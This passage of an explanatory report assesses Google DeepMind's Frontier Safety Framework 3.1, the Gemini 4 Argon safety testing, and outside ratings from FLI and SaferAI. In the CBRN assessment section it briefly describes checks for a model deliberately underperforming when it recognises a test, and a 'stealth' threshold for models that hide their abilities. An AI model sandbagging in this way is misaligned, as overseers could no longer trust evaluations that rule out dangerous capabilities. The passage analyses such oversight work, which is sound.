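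Most of the remaining wording leaves decisions to Google. The company brings in outside experts "as needed" and judges for itself what level of risk is acceptable. The worst case the framework describes is a model at a CCL that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Google will then "aim to share" relevant information with governments, but it does not promise to warn the public.

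Some of this flexibility is hard to avoid. Google acknowledges that risk assessment is a young science and involves subjective judgement. A fixed rule could also require the wrong safeguard for a future model. But outsiders can check whether Google followed its procedure far more easily than they can check whether it reached the right answer.

### What the Frontier Risk review praises and criticises

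The Frontier Risk reviewer considers version 3.1 a meaningful improvement. TCLs make Google act before a risk becomes severe, and with Level 2+ Google takes insiders more seriously. The five steps make the process easier to follow, although many of its elements existed before. The reviewer also tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to write a separate document for regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written one to meet Californian and European rules.

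The main criticism is that Google answers to few people outside the company. The framework does not specify when external experts would take part, what they would do or what information they would get. Anthropic has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The reviewer would like Google to make similar commitments and publish its view of the overall risk from its models.

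Two other criticisms concern the thresholds. The CBRN TCL and CCL differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain how it tells them apart. A number of deaths or a level of economic damage would at least give readers a specific threshold to debate. It is also unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth TCL, which the reviewer calls arguably the most important TCL to get right.

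The framework's governance section is one short paragraph. Google writes that it has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems, but does not explain who makes which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. This may be the framework's most serious weakness, because its thresholds are vague and so much depends on who interprets them. Google's yearly report describes a Launch Review forum that approves releases, but the framework does not identify this forum as the "appropriate governance function".

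### Gemini 4 Argon and the misuse thresholds

Dragan and Popa presented Google's safety work on Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (13 October 2026). The evidence is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long.

Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCLs for biological and cyber risks, which are CBRN uplift level 1 and Cyber uplift level 1 in version 3.1 of the framework. The framework's rules for accepting risk cover models that have reached a threshold and models that have not, but they do not spell out what to do when the tests are inconclusive, as they were here. Applying the safeguards anyway would be the cautious choice.

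Google reports safeguards at several stages, from training to the moment Argon answers a request. It also reports acting against abusive accounts after launch, and it has a trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program. Google tested the misuse safeguards for the same two areas, cyber and CBRN. Coverage evaluations examine how much of the dangerous subject matter the safeguards catch. Robustness tests examine how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, and how serious a successful jailbreak would be.

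The release order was also cautious, with Argon going to cybersecurity defenders first, as Riley (2026) reported on 30 September in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. This fits the framework, which treats a small release as less risky than a public one and counts likely misuse against a model. The order would also have made sense without the framework, because defenders benefit from finding flaws before attackers get the same tool.

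In the CBRN assessment, Google also considered whether Argon recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly. This matters for every threshold, because a low score rules out a dangerous ability only if the model did not deliberately underperform. The stealth TCL is meant to detect models that can hide their abilities in this way.

Google asked independent testers to examine Argon for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks. Version 3.1 of the framework doesn't require this, since it leaves the use of outside experts to Google's judgement. The testing partly addresses the Frontier Risk reviewer's complaint, but Google could drop it for its next model without breaking a commitment. The chapter on the loss-of-control thresholds, which include the two for AI research, has no matching section on external testing.

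Length is a poor measure of rigour, but Google's assessments of the misuse CCLs also differ widely in length. The assessment for manipulation, the least settled threshold, takes up about eleven pages. CBRN gets five pages, and the cyber CCL, which Google could not rule out, gets two.

### Is AI already speeding up Google's research?

For ML R&D, Google considers its own progress as well as test results. Google DeepMind argues that no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does, so Google's own experience is a good guide to what the models can achieve. The argument is reasonable, but it means the best evidence is inside the company.

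Google found in the Argon report that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research from end to end, but that some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that Google's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the lab's production code. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

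The steady index is the better evidence on acceleration. The acceleration CCL depends on the rate of progress, which the index tracks directly, although a change of pace could take several models to show up. The 88% figure is more relevant to automation. It measures how often people took part, not how much time AI saved them, so a researcher who spent two minutes directing an AI through a day's work would still count as human involvement. The figure shows that Google had not handed its research over to AI, but AI could still have sped up that research a lot.

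The explanation for Argon's high score is harder to assess. Extra computing power could plausibly cause progress above the trend, but so could AI assistance, and the two are difficult to separate when both increase at once. More computing power also lets a lab run more AI assistants.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's head, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build its successors.

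The remark and the report do not strictly conflict. Kavukcuoglu was talking about a cause of progress, while the report's finding is about its overall speed. AI could do a large share of the work while progress stays on trend, for instance if each improvement takes more effort than the last. A company could also release models more often without improving them faster.

They still give different impressions of how much AI contributes. If Kavukcuoglu meant gains made since October, the lab may be closer to the acceleration CCL than it was when Google assessed Argon, and the October finding needs updating. If he meant the work that produced Argon, it is hard to see why Google credited the model's above-trend score to computing power and investment but not to AI.

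## How do outside observers judge Google DeepMind's safety publishing?

Outsiders cannot inspect Google's internal evidence, so most judge what it publishes. Two non-profits do this in detail. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their overall safety practices. SaferAI, a risk-management research group, scores the text of their safety frameworks. Both rank Google DeepMind above most other developers but give it low marks.

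### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives Google DeepMind a C, or 2.01 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. The lab came third of nine companies, behind Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28) and ahead of Meta (1.32). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

FLI's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Google DeepMind and four others answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. FLI averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

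The table's 2025 grades come from the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. "Existential safety" is the institute's term for preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Area | July 2025 | July 2026 | Findings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C- | C+ | Documented tests and outside testers, but no formal audit |
| Current harms | C+ | C | Strong watermarking, but lawsuits over deaths and self-harm linked to Character.AI, a separate chatbot company |
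| Safety frameworks | D+ | C | Good use of RAND's security levels, but unclear authority and weaker pause commitments |
| Existential safety | D- | D | Substantial research, but "no explicit safety strategy" |
| Governance and accountability | D | C- | Some whistleblowing arrangements, but complaints of retaliation |
| Information sharing | B | B- | Ahead of most companies, but "largely uncooperative on policy" |

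Google DeepMind's overall score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* rose from 1.76 in July 2025 to 2.08 in the winter 2025 edition, then slipped slightly. Its grade for safety frameworks fell from C+ to C between the winter edition and July 2026, even though the lab had issued version 3.1 of its framework in April.

FLI's reviewers objected most to the loss of pause commitments, promises to stop developing or releasing a model if the safeguards are not ready. They found that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" those in earlier versions of its framework, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also retreated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) argued more broadly that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

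Demis Hassabis said while he was still chief executive that he would support a pause. FLI points out that AI companies make such offers only on the condition that rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and on terms everyone can verify. A company can therefore make the offer sincerely and never have to act on it.

FLI also asks Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer, arrange independent audits and clarify who makes decisions. FLI could not tell which internal body can halt a release independently of the company's leadership. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum, but this only partly answers the question because the forum may itself consist of executives.

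The finding of "no explicit safety strategy" is harder to accept as worded, because the lab has a 2025 technical plan for AGI safety, though a reviewer could reasonably find that plan inadequate. One reviewer rejects its general approach, arguing that studying a model's inner workings may detect a problem without preventing it, and that a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer. Shah and Dragan, whose 2026 essay argues for preserving that reasoning, would disagree. The D grade therefore reflects an unresolved scientific dispute as well as gaps in what the lab has done.

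### How much depends on the graders and the survey

FLI sets no fixed weights within an area, so one reviewer can treat a lawsuit as decisive while another concentrates on test scores. Readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential. Google DeepMind's score has fallen by 0.07 points since the winter edition, which is too small a change to interpret.

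The survey also affects the results. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), FLI's own press release, attributed OpenAI's rise to second place partly to the information the company had shared with the index. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five companies took part in the survey for the winter edition. Google DeepMind's score rose in that edition, but the lab had also issued version 3.0 of its framework in September, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from better practice and how much from better disclosure.

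Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also reflect FLI's own interests. One is whether a company answered FLI's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that opposes such a ban on principle loses credit for transparency even if its position is public.

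The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) are well qualified but not neutral about the industry. In the web edition, two of them comment on the industry as a whole. David Krueger of the University of Montreal calls the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Stuart Russell of Berkeley acknowledges "good work being done on AI safety in the industry" but writes that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

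FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades do not reflect the change of chief executive, the transfer of the responsibility team or the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

### SaferAI's reading of the framework

SaferAI assesses only what a company's framework commits it to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving a firm promise more credit than a phrase like "we may consider".

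SaferAI gave Google DeepMind a score of 20%, which placed it fifth. Anthropic led with 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that no AI company meets. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which is a fairer target than 100%.

| Area | Google DeepMind | Median | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
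| Identifying risks | 22% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 27% | 21% | 41% |
| Governing risks | 12% | 20% | 49% |

Google DeepMind scored above the median in every area except governance, where only two companies scored lower. Stelling and colleagues found that its framework named an unusually large number of councils, but no owner for each risk, no internal audit and no executive responsible for the risk-management process. It also lacked a procedure for escalating incidents. Listing the councils does little to show outsiders which of them makes the decisions.

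The lab did better in its coverage of risks. Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only company to cover all four areas they recommend: cyber attacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It was also the only one to divide misalignment into levels of ability and plan safeguards for each level.

SaferAI had also given Google DeepMind 20% overall earlier in 2025, but the component scores have since changed. In July, Future of Life Institute indicator sheets in the same format gave the lab 17% for identifying risks (*Risk Identification*, 2025) and 16% for governing them (*Risk Governance*, 2025). By December, the score for identifying risks had risen to 22% and the score for governing them had fallen to 12%. The rise is probably due to version 3.0 of the framework, which added harmful manipulation.

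Stelling and colleagues also list three changes since version 1.0 of the framework that lowered the lab's score. The lab made its safeguards depend on adoption by the whole industry, dropped a target date for putting the framework into practice, and replaced a set schedule for testing models with "regular" evaluations. All three changes make it harder for an outsider to show that Google has broken a promise.

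SaferAI's method has its own weaknesses. It credits a company for describing a process, however good or bad the process is, and ignores everything outside the framework. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that ranked third, above Google DeepMind. The December scores predate version 3.1, and FLI notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so anyone quoting the 20% should give its date.

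Google DeepMind does much better against Meta when graders count its research. SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring in more detail. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that also counts research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said in 2025 that Google scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments.

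### Do the documents arrive when promised?

A safety document is most useful when it appears before or with the model it describes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes a pledge by sixteen companies, including Google, to publish protocols for managing severe risks, made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies also promised to be open about how they put their protocols into practice, except where the information is sensitive. Google DeepMind had published the first version of its framework a few days before the summit.

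The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 tested that second promise. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March, calling it experimental. It published a short model card on 16 April and added details of its tests for dangerous abilities on 28 April, more than a month after people could first use the model.

In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the lab to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable and name its outside testers. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested the model.

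The reply addressed whether Google had tested the model, while the letter was mainly about when the public could see the results. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publication, so a formal breach is hard to prove. But the label "experimental" is a weak reason for delay when anyone can use the model, because the label does not make the model's abilities less dangerous.

Google handled the release of Gemini 4 Argon better than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave cybersecurity defenders access on 30 September 2026 and published the safety report on 13 October. That 13-day wait for detailed results was less than half as long as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only a restricted group had the model at first. The report was also far longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's first model card.

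Even so, the first users had access to the model before the public could read why Google could not rule out that it had reached two critical capability levels. The main commitments in the Frontier Safety Framework set no deadline for publishing test results. The improvement is therefore voluntary, and Google could drop it with the next model.

### The weapons pledge and the defence agreement

The Responsibility and Safety Council uses Google's AI Principles as the standard for its reviews. Google wrote the original version in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. That version listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

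In February 2025 Google removed the list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, defended the revision by pointing to global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. These standards are broader and leave far more to the judgement of whoever applies them. A reviewer who could once reject a weapons project because it was on the list now has to argue that the project doesn't meet these standards.

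The April 2026 agreement with the US military is classified, according to press reports. Several employees said they had resigned over it. FLI also cites "retaliation complaints and employee dissent over military contracts" in its assessment of the lab's whistleblowing record. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement would have broken the old pledge, because they cannot see how the military uses the models.

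Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, like Google, dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's reviewers explicitly weighed military work only when grading Anthropic for current harms, so Google DeepMind's C in that area does not show how they judged the defence agreement.

The change can reasonably be defended. A democratic government may have good reasons to use AI in defence, and a company may revise its principles openly. But the change shows that any principle on the hub describes the company's policy on the day someone reads it, and offers little assurance about the policy a few years later.

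### Limits on publishing research

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal rules for publishing research. It described a stricter approval process and a six-month delay for generative AI papers the lab considered strategic. One researcher said the lab was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or that made Gemini look bad compared with rival models. The company responded that it remained committed to publishing and that the new rules preserved its teams' ability to do so.

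Delaying a paper on how to build a stronger model can be sensible, and may even help safety by slowing the spread of dangerous abilities. But holding back an unflattering result can mislead readers. If a lab tested five safeguards, found that one worked and published only that study, readers would overestimate how often such safeguards succeed, even if the study itself was sound.

The report does not establish that Google DeepMind suppressed safety findings, and the lab's safety researchers have continued to post some disappointing results on the Alignment Forum. If the lab has published no failures of a particular safeguard, that is weak evidence that the safeguard works. The lab may have found no failures, may not have looked, or may have kept the results to itself.
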